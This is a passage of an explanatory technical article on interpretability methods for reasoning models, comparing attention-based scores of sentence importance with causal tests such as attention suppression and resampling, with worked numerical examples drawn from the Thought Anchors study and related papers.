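# How far attention scores and causal tests agree on which reasoning steps matter

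## What it means for a reasoning step to matter

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace often runs to more than a hundred sentences. Much of it is routine arithmetic and restating, but one of the sentences may have determined the model's answer. Researchers have two broad ways to look for such a sentence. They can measure how much the model attends to each sentence in its later computation, or they can change something, for instance by hiding a sentence or having the model write a different one, and measure what happens. Both approaches score each step, here meaning one sentence, and so produce a ranking of the steps. The practical question is whether the two rankings put the same sentences at the top.

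One reason to compare attention scores with causal tests is that the scores take less computation. A model produces attention weights whenever it runs, while interventions need extra runs. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a paper about predicting important steps from a model's internal activity, says the usual intervention takes hundreds of rollouts per prompt, which is too much computation at scale. A rollout is one sampled continuation of the trace to a final answer. If a score that took little computation picked out the same sentences, most of those rollouts would be unnecessary. Bogdan and Macar, who helped develop several of the scores, also see a use for them in debugging. Someone trying to find where a trace went wrong needs a short list of sentences to look at, and Bogdan and Macar warn that reading the transcript often misses the ones with the largest effect.

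The published evidence is mixed. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that their scores agree more often than chance would predict, with correlations mostly around 0.2 on a scale from -1 to 1. *Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, a replication on legal reasoning, found little overlap between the measures and contrasts this with the "high correlations" of the original. But 0.2 is not high, so the two results differ less than that wording suggests. The replication also used different models for different techniques, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between the models.

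### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probability that each token comes next. If there were only two candidates, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Some scores use a token's log probability, the logarithm of its probability, which is closer to zero for more likely tokens.

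The model turns its input into logits through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers that the model keeps for every token position. Information moves between positions only through attention. Each layer has a number of attention heads, and for each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every token before it. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so more attention to one sentence means less for the rest. The head then collects information from each position in proportion to its weight, but what it collects depends on the numbers stored there.

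The main model in *Thought Anchors* has 1,920 attention heads (48 layers of 40), and its average trace has 4,208 tokens, which gives about 17 billion attention weights per trace. Averaging over sentences makes this manageable, since a trace of 144 sentences has only about 10,300 sentence pairs. Bogdan and Macar also work with sentences because one sentence often states a single proposition. A token is too small to do that, and a paragraph can combine several steps.

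### What a step can act on

Interpretability research, the study of how models compute their outputs, has mostly looked at a single forward pass, the run of the network that produces one token. *Global CoT Analysis* contrasts the tools for this with newer methods that follow a reasoning trace across hundreds of passes. Within one pass, it is fairly clear that a component matters if changing it changes the output. Importance is harder to define for a sentence in a trace, because the model reads its own earlier output at every pass. A sentence can affect the next few tokens, which sentences appear later, and the final answer, and it may affect one of these a lot and another very little.

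One trace that Bogdan and colleagues examined shows the difference. The problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first takes a shortcut, multiplying five digits by four bits each to get 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in four bits, and the initial zero does not count. In sentence 13, the model proposes converting the number to decimal. It does the conversion over the next twenty sentences, gets 419,430, and from that finds the correct answer, 19. When the researchers had the model generate sentence 13 again, alternatives with a different meaning typically led to wrong answers.

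Sentence 29 of the same trace adds 393,216 and 24,576 to get 417,792. Sentence 30 begins with that total, so sentence 29 matters a great deal for the next few tokens. It probably matters little for the final answer, because a model that had to write sentence 29 again at that point would almost certainly do the same sum. Researchers call such a step overdetermined. A score of importance for the next tokens could easily rank sentence 29 above sentence 13, while a score of importance for the answer would rank it below, and both rankings would be correct.

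The direct effect of a step is its influence on later predictions when all the text in between stays the same. Its total effect is its influence by every route, including through the later text it causes the model to write. Sentence 13 presumably affects the answer mostly indirectly, by leading the model to compute 419,430, which is already in the text by the time the model writes "19".

The software samples each token, so the same problem can produce many different traces. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) describes the trace up to a given sentence as defining a probability distribution over everything that could follow. The rest of any one trace is a single draw from that distribution. One trace therefore cannot show whether a sentence that comes before a correct answer made that answer more or less likely. This is why scores aimed at the final answer use the distribution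 of answers over many rollouts.

Researchers must also choose when to ask for the answer. They can cut the trace after a sentence and ask for an answer immediately, or let the model continue. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) took the first approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They truncated traces or inserted mistakes into them, and found that models' use of their written reasoning varied greatly from task to task. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces at successive points and read the answer distribution from the next-token probabilities. Cutting is quick, but it doesn't capture the effect of a step that only helps later. Right after sentence 13, the model has proposed a conversion but done none of it, and Bogdan and colleagues report that an answer forced at that point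 doesn't reveal the sentence's role.

Other researchers look at how likely the later text was rather than at the final answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* relates each unit of a trace to the log probability of generating later units. This measure concerns only the exact words in the trace, whereas a method that generates new text can test whether a later sentence with roughly the same meaning still appears.

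### Observing and intervening

Suppose a visitor wants to know which pages of a family's cookbook matter to what the family eats. The visitor could look for stains, since the most stained pages will tend to be for the dishes the family eats most often. This is an association, which the visitor can observe without changing anything. To find out what effect a page has, the visitor has to intervene, for example by removing it for a month. The family may keep cooking the dish from memory, in which case the stains were a poor guide. Or removing a nearly clean page may change the family's meals, because it held the weekly menu, which everybody followed after one person had read it once.

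An attention score measures how much weight later tokens put on a sentence. The weight may be high because the computation depends on the sentence, but the same information may also be available elsewhere in the trace, in which case losing the sentence would change little. Bogdan and colleagues consider heightened attention a plausible way for important sentences to exert their influence, but state that attention weights alone are not a causal measure. They take their attention scores from "receiver heads", which concentrate on a few distant earlier sentences. For causal evidence, they use two interventions: attention suppression, which prevents later tokens from attending to a sentence, and resampling, in which the model regenerates the sentence and everything after it.

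*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) also pairs observation with intervention, on smaller pieces of text. It analysed attention between the reasoning and the answer, then found that modifying the model's internal activity at key reasoning tokens could flip the answer. This is good evidence that some of those tokens affect the answer, but it does not establish the much stronger claim that ranking steps by attention would match ranking them by effect.

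### Measuring a change in probabilities

Both interventions use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Take a problem with two possible answers. Without a certain sentence the model gives each answer half the time, (0.5, 0.5). With the sentence it gives the first answer nine times out of ten, (0.9, 0.1). The divergence of the first distribution from the second is

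0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Bogdan and colleagues put the distribution without the sentence first, so a sentence that takes the model from an even split to 90% scores 0.51 nats, and one that takes it from 90% back to an even split scores 0.37. KL divergence also registers a shift from one wrong answer to another, which a comparison of accuracy would miss.

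Sampling noise affects the bottom of any such ranking. Even if a sentence has no effect, two batches of 100 rollouts will differ a little by chance. When two answers are about equally likely, the estimated divergence from chance alone averages roughly 0.01 nats. A score of 0.51 is far above that, but the order among sentences that score 0.01 or 0.02 is mostly noise, so there is no reason to expect any other score to reproduce it.

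Attention suppression uses the same formula, but with distributions over the next token instead of the final answer. The sizes of the two kinds of score are therefore not comparable, which is one reason comparisons between methods use rankings.

### The Thought Anchors study

Most of the evidence on agreement between the scores comes from one study, *Thought Anchors*, by Paul Bogdan, Uzay Macar, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy. The design and figures below come from the version published in June 2025, which the team has since revised. The study's main model is R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with about 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

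The problems come from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition-level mathematics problems. Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and picked ten challenging ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This restriction makes sense because, on a problem that the model always gets right, replacing one sentence will rarely change the answer, so nearly every sentence would score close to zero. The results therefore describe problems that the model solves only some of the time.

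For each problem, the team took one correct and one incorrect trace, giving 20 traces with an average of 144.2 sentences. They left out sentences after the model had settled on an answer, defined as the point from which more than 98% of resamples agree. At 100 rollouts per sentence, scoring every sentence of an average trace would take about 14,400 rollouts.

A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the sentences into eight categories by function. The largest is computation (32.7% of sentences), followed by recalling facts (20.1%), planning (15.5%) and what the team calls uncertainty management (14.0%), which covers backtracking and expressions of doubt. Claims about which kinds of sentence matter depend on these labels, though the scores do not.

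Twenty traces is a small sample, and they are not fully independent, because traces of the same problem often share much of their approach. The team repeated the resampling and receiver-head analyses, but not attention suppression, on a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same ten questions. That replication compares average scores by sentence category. The correlations between methods, which are the most direct evidence of whether the rankings agree, come only from the Qwen model.

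Both are small models from early 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made them by training existing Qwen and Llama models on the output of its much larger R1 model. Researchers often use such models for practical reasons. *From Reasoning to Answer*, which studies three of them with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, cites their accessible traces and moderate size. Ballon and colleagues worked with newer open models of up to 120 billion parameters, but they studied truncated traces, not attention. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, but their developers do not release the weights, so outside researchers cannot read or block their attention. A present-day model would also need much harder problems to fail half the time. It is not yet known whether the rankings would agree better or worse on its traces for those problems.

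## Scores computed from attention weights

Published attention scores differ in which later tokens they count, which heads they use, and whether a step gets a higher score simply for being long. Each choice can change how the steps rank.

### Computing the receiver-head score

Bogdan and colleagues conjectured that particular heads are responsible for the attention to important sentences, so their method finds those heads before it scores sentences. It starts from each head's token-by-token matrix, where each row holds the weights from one token to the tokens before it. For every pair of sentences, the method averages the weights from all tokens of the later sentence to all tokens of the earlier one.

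Suppose sentence 6 has two tokens and sentence 1 has three. The first token of sentence 6 attends to the three tokens of sentence 1 with weights of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.04, and the second with weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02. The six weights add up to 0.18, so the entry for this pair in a sentence-by-sentence matrix is their average, 0.03. Because the entry is an average, a sentence doesn't score higher just for having more tokens.

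The method then averages each column below the diagonal, which gives the attention that a sentence receives from the sentences after it. It leaves out the nearest four, so that the result reflects distant connections and not the attention between neighbours. In a trace of eight sentences, only six pairs remain. With invented values for one head, they might look like this:

| Later sentence | Attention to sentence 1 | Attention to sentence 2 | Attention to sentence 3 |
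|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.03 | – | – |
| 7 | 0.01 | 0.06 | – |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Column average | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In this head, sentence 2 gets the most attention from distant later sentences. Sentences 4 to 8 have no later sentence far enough away, so they have no column average. In a longer trace, the last five sentences also have no average, and the ones just before them have an average over very few rows.

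Next, the method measures how strongly each head concentrates on a few sentences. It uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. Three columns are too few to show how this works, since any three numbers that are not all equal have a kurtosis of 1.5. Take instead a head with ten column averages, nine of 0.01 and one of 0.11. The mean is 0.02, so nine of the deviations are -0.01 and one is 0.09. The variance is

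(9 · 0.01² + 0.09²) / 10 = 0.0009,

and the kurtosis is

(9 · 0.01⁴ + 0.09⁴) / (10 · 0.0009²) ≈ 8.1.

If two of the ten averages were 0.11, the kurtosis would fall to 3.25. With five of each, it would be 1.0, the lowest value possible. High kurtosis therefore identifies heads that concentrate their attention on very few sentences. It doesn't depend on how much attention those sentences get, since nine averages of 0.001 and one of 0.011 also give 8.1, so a head can have high kurtosis even if it puts almost no weight on distant text.

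Finally, the method averages each head's kurtosis over all the traces and keeps the heads with the highest values, called receiver heads. A sentence's receiver-head score is the mean of its column averages across these heads. If the head in the table were one of two receiver heads, and the other gave sentence 2 a column average of 0.04, the sentence would score 0.06.

### How stable the score is

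For a given trace and set of heads, the score has no sampling noise, because the same model produces the same weights for the same text. The set of heads could still depend on which problems the researchers used. To check this, Bogdan and colleagues computed every head's kurtosis separately on each half of the problems. The two sets of values correlated at .67 across heads, so a head that concentrates its attention on some problems tends to do so on others, though with plenty of exceptions. All ten problems should give a more stable ordering than five. With the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard correction for this, the estimated reliability of the full set is 2 · 0.67 / (1 + 0.67), or about .80.

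A second test measured whether receiver heads give high scores to the same sentences. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, the sentence scores of any two heads correlated at .60 on average. Bogdan and colleagues consider this consistent with some sentences being important and these heads identifying them. But randomly selected heads correlated at .45, so most of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads. That shared agreement could come from content that many heads use, or simply from a sentence's position in the trace.

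The case for selecting receiver heads has to rest on their predicting effects better, because a ranking averaged over them is hardly more repeatable than one averaged over as many random heads. Averaging over many heads cancels out their individual differences. By the general form of the same formula, an average over 16 heads has a reliability of about .96 if they correlate at .60, as receiver heads do, and about .93 if they correlate at .45, as random heads do. The two rankings would probably also look similar.

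Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, reimplemented the score and tried to remove the part common to all heads. For each trace, they averaged the column averages over all of the model's heads, subtracted this shared profile from each head's column averages, and computed the excess kurtosis of what remained (kurtosis minus 3, where 3 is the value for a normal distribution). This changes which heads qualify, but the sentence scores still use the original column averages, which include the shared profile.

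Hartman and colleagues also tested whether two models rank sentences alike. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-3B the same 128 traces, all generated by the Qwen model, and scored the sentences using each model's own receiver heads. Before the Llama model had any training on such traces, the Spearman rank correlation between the two models' scores averaged .70 on mathematics problems and .67 on MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects. Training the Llama model on the Qwen model's traces raised these averages to .78 and .71.

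A model that did not write a trace can reproduce much of the ranking, which suggests that the ranking depends heavily on the text itself, including each sentence's position. The two models agreed less on the highest-scoring sentences, which are the ones that matter for debugging. Before training, their top-five lists typically shared two or three sentences on the mathematics problems and about two on MMLU.

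### How many heads to keep

No rule determines how many heads count as receiver heads. Bogdan and colleagues used 16, less than 1% of the heads in their Qwen model, to compare types of sentence. They used 64 when correlating the scores with their causal measures, and 32 for the trace about the base-16 number. In that trace, they used the high-scoring sentences to mark out chunks, such as setting up the decimal conversion (sentences 13 to 19) and carrying it out (20 to 33).

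For the Llama model, they used 64 heads because this gave more pronounced differences between sentence types. Choosing the number for that reason probably made the differences look larger than they would have with a number fixed in advance, although the same types ranked highest either way. Hartman and colleagues used 24, 28 or 32 heads of a single model in different experiments. In that model, the median head had a kurtosis of 7.5, and the top 5% of heads had a kurtosis of at least 23.2. A typical head therefore already concentrates on a few sentences to some extent. Receiver heads are the ones that do so most, and these figures don't suggest a natural cutoff between them and the rest.

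It is also unclear whether receiver heads have much to do with training a model to reason. Bogdan and colleagues ran the reasoning traces through the base version of Qwen-14B, which has not had that training, and identified its 16 heads with the highest kurtosis too. The top-scoring sentences received 1.8 times as much attention through these heads in the reasoning model as in the base model, and low-scoring sentences received less. The same comparison for Llama-8B showed no difference, and the team calls its conclusion "somewhat tenuous". Since only one of the two comparisons showed a difference, receiver heads could well be an ordinary feature of language models that appears when they read a long trace. The agreement that Hartman and colleagues found before training fits this reading.

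### Averaging over every head

A simpler score averages the column averages over all heads instead of only selected ones. Hartman and colleagues subtract this same profile as a baseline. Computing it doesn't require choosing how many heads to use or using traces to find them.

Its main weakness is that many heads carry little information about particular steps. *From Reasoning to Answer* describes heads in the earliest layers that spread their attention almost evenly over preceding tokens such as punctuation and prepositions. Including these heads makes the steps look more alike. If a score adds up weights instead of averaging them, they also raise the scores of long passages, just because these contain more tokens. The same study found that a noticeable share of attention goes to the marker at the very start of the input, which is called an attention sink. That share carries no information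 about the steps and leaves less attention for them.

*Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026) also averages over all heads and layers, but it uses attention from only one token. At intervals, the researchers insert a short request for a summary into the trace, ending with the marker that closes the reasoning, and record the attention weight from that marker to each earlier token. The paper takes this method from Choi and colleagues (2025). The method can score steps in an unfinished trace, before there is an answer, but the inserted request might change the attention weights it measures.

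### Attention from the final answer

Other scores use only the attention from the answer to each step. In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) add up the attention weights from the last token of the answer to all the tokens of a step. They average these weights over the heads of a single layer, by default the last one.

To see what the score reflects, Fang and colleagues labelled 4,355 steps in traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for competition mathematics problems. The mean score was 0.0065 for informative steps, 0.0033 for repetitive steps (whose content a later step states more fully) and 0.0021 for irrelevant steps. The labels record what human readers thought a step contributed, so the result is evidence that the score agrees with readers, not that it agrees with a causal test. The averages could also differ this way even if the score ranked many steps in a single trace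 wrongly. Fang and colleagues note that the scores vary with a trace's length and structure, and they do not rely on the raw scores when filtering new traces.

Adding up the weights favours long steps. A step of 50 tokens, each with a weight of 0.0001, scores 0.005, while a step of 10 tokens, each with twice that weight, scores 0.002. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtFold*, divide by the number of tokens in the step, which would rank the shorter step first. They also average over all the tokens of the answer and use the middle layer, reasoning that early layers mostly reflect local word patterns and the last layers are too specialised in predicting the next token.

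The two teams therefore prefer different layers, and each has a test in which its own choice did best. Both tests measure how well a larger system works when it uses the scores. Fang and colleagues' system detects wrong answers, and it did clearly worse with layers 0 to 7 than with the last layer. Liu and colleagues' system trains a model to write shorter traces. The choice of layer hardly mattered there, with accuracy at 78.7% for the first layer, 79.0% for the middle one and 78.9% for the last.

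Liu and colleagues conclude that their criterion is fairly robust, but the accuracies could easily be this close even if the layers ranked the steps quite differently. *ThoughtFold* uses the score only to choose which steps to try removing, and it accepts a removal if the model still gets the right answer at least three times out of four. A poor ranking would waste some attempts, but this check would catch most of the damage.

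The scores also depend on which part of the answer supplies the attention. *From Reasoning to Answer* averages over the whole answer, which in its models is a written solution and not just a number. The study identified the ten heads in each model with the most attention from the answer to the reasoning, most of them in the middle layers. As the model writes its solution, the heads that the study examined closely tend to move through the trace in order from the beginning. For such a head, an early answer token and a late one would rank the steps very differently, and an average over the answer would spread the credit across every step that the solution repeats. Fang and colleagues compared several options. With one of their detectors, the last token scored 86.4, the average over the answer 86.3, and the first token 82.2, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

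*FROST* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the attention between each sentence of the trace and a single token where the answer begins. The paper illustrates the result with one school-level word problem. Attention is nearly uniform in the model's early layers, as in *From Reasoning to Answer*. In layers 30 and 40, a few sentences account for much of the attention and many have almost none, but a single problem can't show how common such concentration is.

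All of these answer-based scores can underrate the steps that led to the result, because the trace usually states the result before the model writes its answer. In the base-16 problem, sentence 41 states that the number has 19 bits. The model can copy the answer from there without attending to sentence 13, where it proposed the conversion that led to it. A score based on the answer's attention would probably rank sentence 41 far above sentence 13. The receiver-head score at least includes the attention that sentence 13 receives from the sentences in between.

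### What the scores cost

In principle, researchers can save the attention weights while the model writes the trace, but the weights take up a lot of storage. An average trace from Bogdan and colleagues has 17 billion weights, which would fill about 34 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the amount grows with the square of the trace's length. For this reason, much of the software that runs language models never writes out the full matrix of weights.

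Hartman and colleagues instead record the weights by running the finished trace through the model again. This takes much less time than writing the trace because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. If the software immediately reduces each head's matrix to values for sentence pairs, it has to store only about 20 million numbers for an average trace. Researchers need to find the receiver heads only once per model, and the team used 10 traces for this in one analysis and 200 in another. After that, the software needs to record only the selected heads. A score that averages over all heads doesn't require this search, but the software has to process every head for every trace.

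Long traces remain a problem. Hartman and colleagues truncated them to 4,096 tokens when scoring sentences. Fang and colleagues collected traces from Qwen3-8B on programming problems that averaged 7,808 tokens, so the same limit would discard nearly half of a typical one.

Attention from the last token of the answer takes far less space because it is a single row of the matrix. For one layer of the main model in *Thought Anchors*, that is about 170,000 numbers for an average trace. Fang and colleagues still consider computing the scores for every new trace a significant overhead. They use the scores only to train a small network, which then filters steps without attention weights. The method in *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* must process the inserted request each time it scores the steps.

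Computing any of these scores takes much less compute than resampling. For a closed model whose traces are public, researchers could run an open model on the text and use its attention weights instead. The correlations of about .7 between two models' rankings suggest that much of the order would stay the same, but the top-ranked sentences could be quite different.

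## Scores from blocking attention to a step

Attention suppression changes the attention weights that the scores above are computed from. Bogdan and colleagues stop the model from attending to one sentence of a finished trace and measure how much its predictions for the later sentences change. This gives a score for each pair of sentences, and averaging those scores gives a score for each step.

### The procedure

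The model writes nothing new. It only processes the existing trace again:

1. Run the model over the whole trace and save the probabilities it predicts at every token.
2. Choose a sentence and run the model over the trace again, this time blocking every later token from attending to that sentence, in every layer and every head.
3. At each later token, compute the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the saved ones.
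4. Take the logarithm of each divergence, and average the logarithms within each later sentence.
5. Repeat 2 to 4 for every other sentence.

Suppose the blocked sentence is number 2, and sentence 5 has three tokens with divergences of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1 nats. Their natural logarithms are -3.91, -0.69 and -2.30, so the score for this pair of sentences is the average, -2.30. Divergences below 1 have negative logarithms, and among negative scores, one closer to zero means a larger effect. Each run fills one column of a matrix, with an entry for every later sentence. To get a single score for a step, Bogdan and colleagues average its column, leaving out the nearest four sentences, as they do for the receiver-head score.

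Scoring all of the roughly 10,300 sentence pairs in a 144-sentence trace takes 145 forward passes, including one without blocking. Resampling the same trace takes about 14,400 rollouts, each much slower than a forward pass over text of similar length. The software could roughly halve the computation for blocking by reusing its results for the text up to the blocked sentence, which blocking doesn't affect.

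Unlike a single score per step, the matrix shows which sentences are linked. In the trace about the base-16 number, suppressing sentence 12, where the model decides to check its answer of 20 bits, had a marked effect on sentence 43, where the model notes that the new answer is 19. Suppressing sentence 43 in turn affected sentence 65, where the model asks why the answers differ. Bogdan and colleagues found these links by looking for local peaks in the matrix. The links are plausible, but they come from one trace whose text already suggested them, so this is more an illustration than a test.

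Before the technique was used on reasoning traces, Mor Geva and colleagues (2023) used it to study how a model recalls facts, and called it attention knockout. They blocked the last token of a prompt from attending to the subject of the fact, a few neighbouring layers at a time, to find the layers where information about the subject reached the last token. Blocking every layer at once can't identify those layers, but it stops later tokens from attending to the sentence at any layer.

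### What happens to the other weights

A head computes a raw score for each token it can attend to, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax, the same operation that turns logits into probabilities. To block a token, the software sets its raw score to minus infinity, so that its exponential, and therefore its weight, is zero.

Take a head that is choosing between four earlier sentences, and pretend for simplicity that each has only one token:

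| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated score | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Normal weight | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Weight with sentence 2 blocked | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The sum falls from 10 to 6, so every remaining weight grows by the same factor. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* gives the general rule, which is to divide each remaining weight by 1 minus the total weight on the blocked text. Sentence 3's weight becomes 0.20 / (1 - 0.40) = 0.33. In a head that puts most of its attention on the marker at the start of the input, most of the freed weight also goes there.

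Blocking therefore removes what the head collected from sentence 2 and makes it collect more from everything else. Suppose that one of the numbers stored at sentence 2 is 5, and the corresponding number at each of the other sentences is 2. The head's output for that number is normally

0.10 · 2 + 0.40 · 5 + 0.20 · 2 + 0.30 · 2 = 3.2,

and with sentence 2 blocked it is 2. In general, the output changes by the blocked weight times the difference between the weighted average of the other content and the blocked content, here 0.40 · (2 - 5) = -1.2. If sentence 2 had also stored a 2, the output would not have changed at all, despite the 40% of attention that the sentence received.

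This is the change in one head of one layer. Later layers process the altered output and may amplify or cancel the change before it reaches the predictions.

### Why this estimates a direct effect

Suppression estimates a step's direct effect because it keeps the text between that step and the one being predicted fixed. If sentence 2 led the model to write sentences 3 and 4, those sentences stay the same when the model predicts sentence 5, so the score misses any influence that sentence 2 has through their wording. Resampling measures the total effect, which includes that influence.

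The procedure must stop all later tokens from attending to the chosen sentence, not just the tokens whose predictions it measures. For example, the procedure might block attention to sentence 2 and measure predictions in sentence 5. Normally, the model attends to sentence 2 while processing sentence 3 and stores the results in the numbers it keeps for sentence 3's tokens. If the procedure blocked only sentence 5's tokens, they could still get much of the same information from those stored numbers. When all later tokens are blocked, the model processes sentences 3 and 4 without attending to sentence 2, so their stored numbers reflect sentence 2 only through the wording of sentences 3 and 4.

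"Direct" therefore means that an effect doesn't depend on which words the model wrote in between. A route from sentence 2 to sentence 5 through the numbers stored at sentence 3 still counts as direct. Testing whether sentence 5 attends to sentence 2 itself would require blocking one pair of sentences at a time, which would take about 10,300 passes for an average trace instead of 145.

A small direct effect doesn't make a step unimportant, since the later text may repeat everything that the model needed from it.

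### Two assumptions

Bogdan and colleagues say the method assumes that the logits at a sentence's tokens capture what the sentence means, and that suppressing attention doesn't cause problems by putting the model in a situation unlike anything in its training.

Logits depend on exact wording, so if suppression makes "Now, adding these up" less likely and "Next, I add these" more likely, the divergence can be large even though the step is the same. The divergence can also be small when the meaning changes, if that meaning depends on one digit and the probabilities of the other twenty tokens hardly change. To test the assumption that divergence tracks meaning, researchers could block attention to a sentence, let the model write the later sentence afresh several times, and compare the meanings. If pairs with high scores mostly produced the same step in other words, the assumption would have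 failed.

*Understanding Reasoning with Thought Anchors and Probes*, the replication on legal reasoning, has a likely example. When a model judged a drug case, sentence 3 of its trace had a notable effect on sentence 19. Both sentences begin "The prosecution says" and mention the threshold. The replication suggests that this link, and several other long-range ones, may come from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current words and make whatever followed them more likely. Removing sentence 3 takes away text the model could copy, which would raise the divergence even if the reasoning in sentence 19 did not depend on sentence 3.

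A related weakness is that the model predicts each token of the later sentence with that sentence's earlier tokens in context. After "Alternatively, maybe I can", the decision to try something else is already in the text, and the remaining tokens mostly fill in the details. If a blocked sentence affects that decision, most of its effect may fall on the first token or two. If the divergence is 1 nat at the first of 20 tokens and 0.01 at each of the rest, the plain average is only 0.06.

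Blocking a sentence may give the model unfamiliar input, because these models normally have access to all the earlier text. The model may read a total without access to the calculation behind it, and heads that usually attend to the previous token cannot do so at the start of the next sentence. Bogdan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. An average sentence in their traces has about 29 tokens, less than 1% of the text, so the disturbance is probably small for most later tokens and largest just after the blocked sentence.

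A useful control would be to insert an irrelevant sentence into the trace and suppress it, which should barely change the predictions. If they changed about as much as they do for ordinary sentences, the scores would mostly be measuring the disturbance caused by suppression itself. Bogdan and colleagues instead compared suppression with resampling, which doesn't depend on either assumption, and found a positive but weak correlation. This is decent evidence that the suppression scores aren't pure noise, but it doesn't show that the assumptions hold for any particular pair of sentences, and the correlation is weak enough that they could fail for many pairs.

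### Deleting the sentence

The June 2025 version of *Thought Anchors* describes suppressing attention to a sentence. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which cites the later workshop version, describes two forms of the method: suppressing attention to the sentence or removing it from the input. The revision seems to have added removal without changing the core of the procedure, since it still uses the KL divergence and the logarithm. Removal is practical because it requires only the model's output probabilities, not access to its attention.

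The legal replication deleted sentences instead of suppressing attention to them because deletion was simpler to program. According to the paper, the two methods differ only in the positions of the later tokens. This is nearly right, since a sentence that every later token is blocked from attending to in every layer can't affect those tokens, just as if it were absent. But deleting 29 tokens moves all the later text 29 positions closer to the text before the cut, and attention in Qwen and Llama models depends on the distance between tokens. Suppression keeps the original distances, while deletion closes the gap and so produces something more like ordinary text, though possibly with a step missing.

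Deletion can also change the tokens around the cut, because the tokenizer may merge a line break with whatever is next to it. The method compares predictions token by token, so it needs to match these tokens to those in the original. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that the matching procedure in the *Thought Anchors* code often failed for this reason, and replaces it with one that finds the later sentence in both texts and then aligns its tokens.

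Using deletion, the legal replication found that sentences depend most on the one immediately before them. When it deleted sentences from the case description, the trace sentences that changed most were those that restated the deleted fact. Neither result is surprising for a measure of direct effects on wording, but they mean that a ranking based on all later sentences could largely reflect how much each step affects the next one. This is a good reason to leave out the nearest sentences.

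### Other ways to measure the change

The logarithm in the fourth step of the procedure looks like a technicality, but it can reverse a ranking. Suppose that blocking sentence A produces divergences of 0.001, 0.01 and 1 at the three tokens of a later sentence, while blocking sentence B produces 0.1 at each:

| | Average divergence | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence A | 0.34 | -3.84 |
| Sentence B | 0.10 | -2.30 |

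A has the larger effect in the plain average because of one token, but B has the larger effect with logarithms, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 then counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1. Logarithms keep a single token from dominating the average, but they also give a lot of weight to tiny changes at tokens the model was going to write anyway. If the token behind A's effect is the digit that decides a calculation, the plain average seems the better measure.

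*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that the *Thought Anchors* paper specifies a logarithm in calculating suppression scores, but its code leaves the logarithm out. The version without it did better in the tests reported in *Local Causal Attribution*. Comparing suppression scores from different studies therefore requires checking which version each one used.

The same team's own method, AttriCoT, deletes steps and measures the change in the log probability of the tokens the model wrote, instead of the KL divergence. Suppose deleting a step changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.22 nats. But if the model wrote the first token, the step has no effect by AttriCoT's measure, because that token's probability is still 0.6.

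The better measure depends on the question. Log probability helps explain why a particular sentence appeared, while KL divergence also reflects changes in what the model might have written instead. The change in log probability also shows whether a step made the later text more or less likely, whereas KL divergence is positive in both cases. Log probability requires storing only one number per token, instead of a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

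The team also tried a form of suppression that needs less computation. It sets the attention weights on a step to zero in only one layer, passes the altered output through the rest of that layer, and then sends it straight to the logits, skipping any layers above. This takes one full pass for the whole trace, plus a short calculation for each step. But if the blocked layer is a middle or late one, the layers below have already carried information from the step into later tokens, and the method leaves that information in place. The best layer to block also varied, from about halfway up in one model to three-quarters of the way up in two others. In the team's tests, the resulting rankings predicted the effects of removing steps much less well than rankings from full passes did.

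## Scores from resampling a step

Unlike attention suppression, which keeps the later text fixed, resampling has the model write it again. Researchers cut the trace just before a step and have the model generate the rest many times. The step mattered if the final answers differ a lot from those the model gives when the original step is kept.

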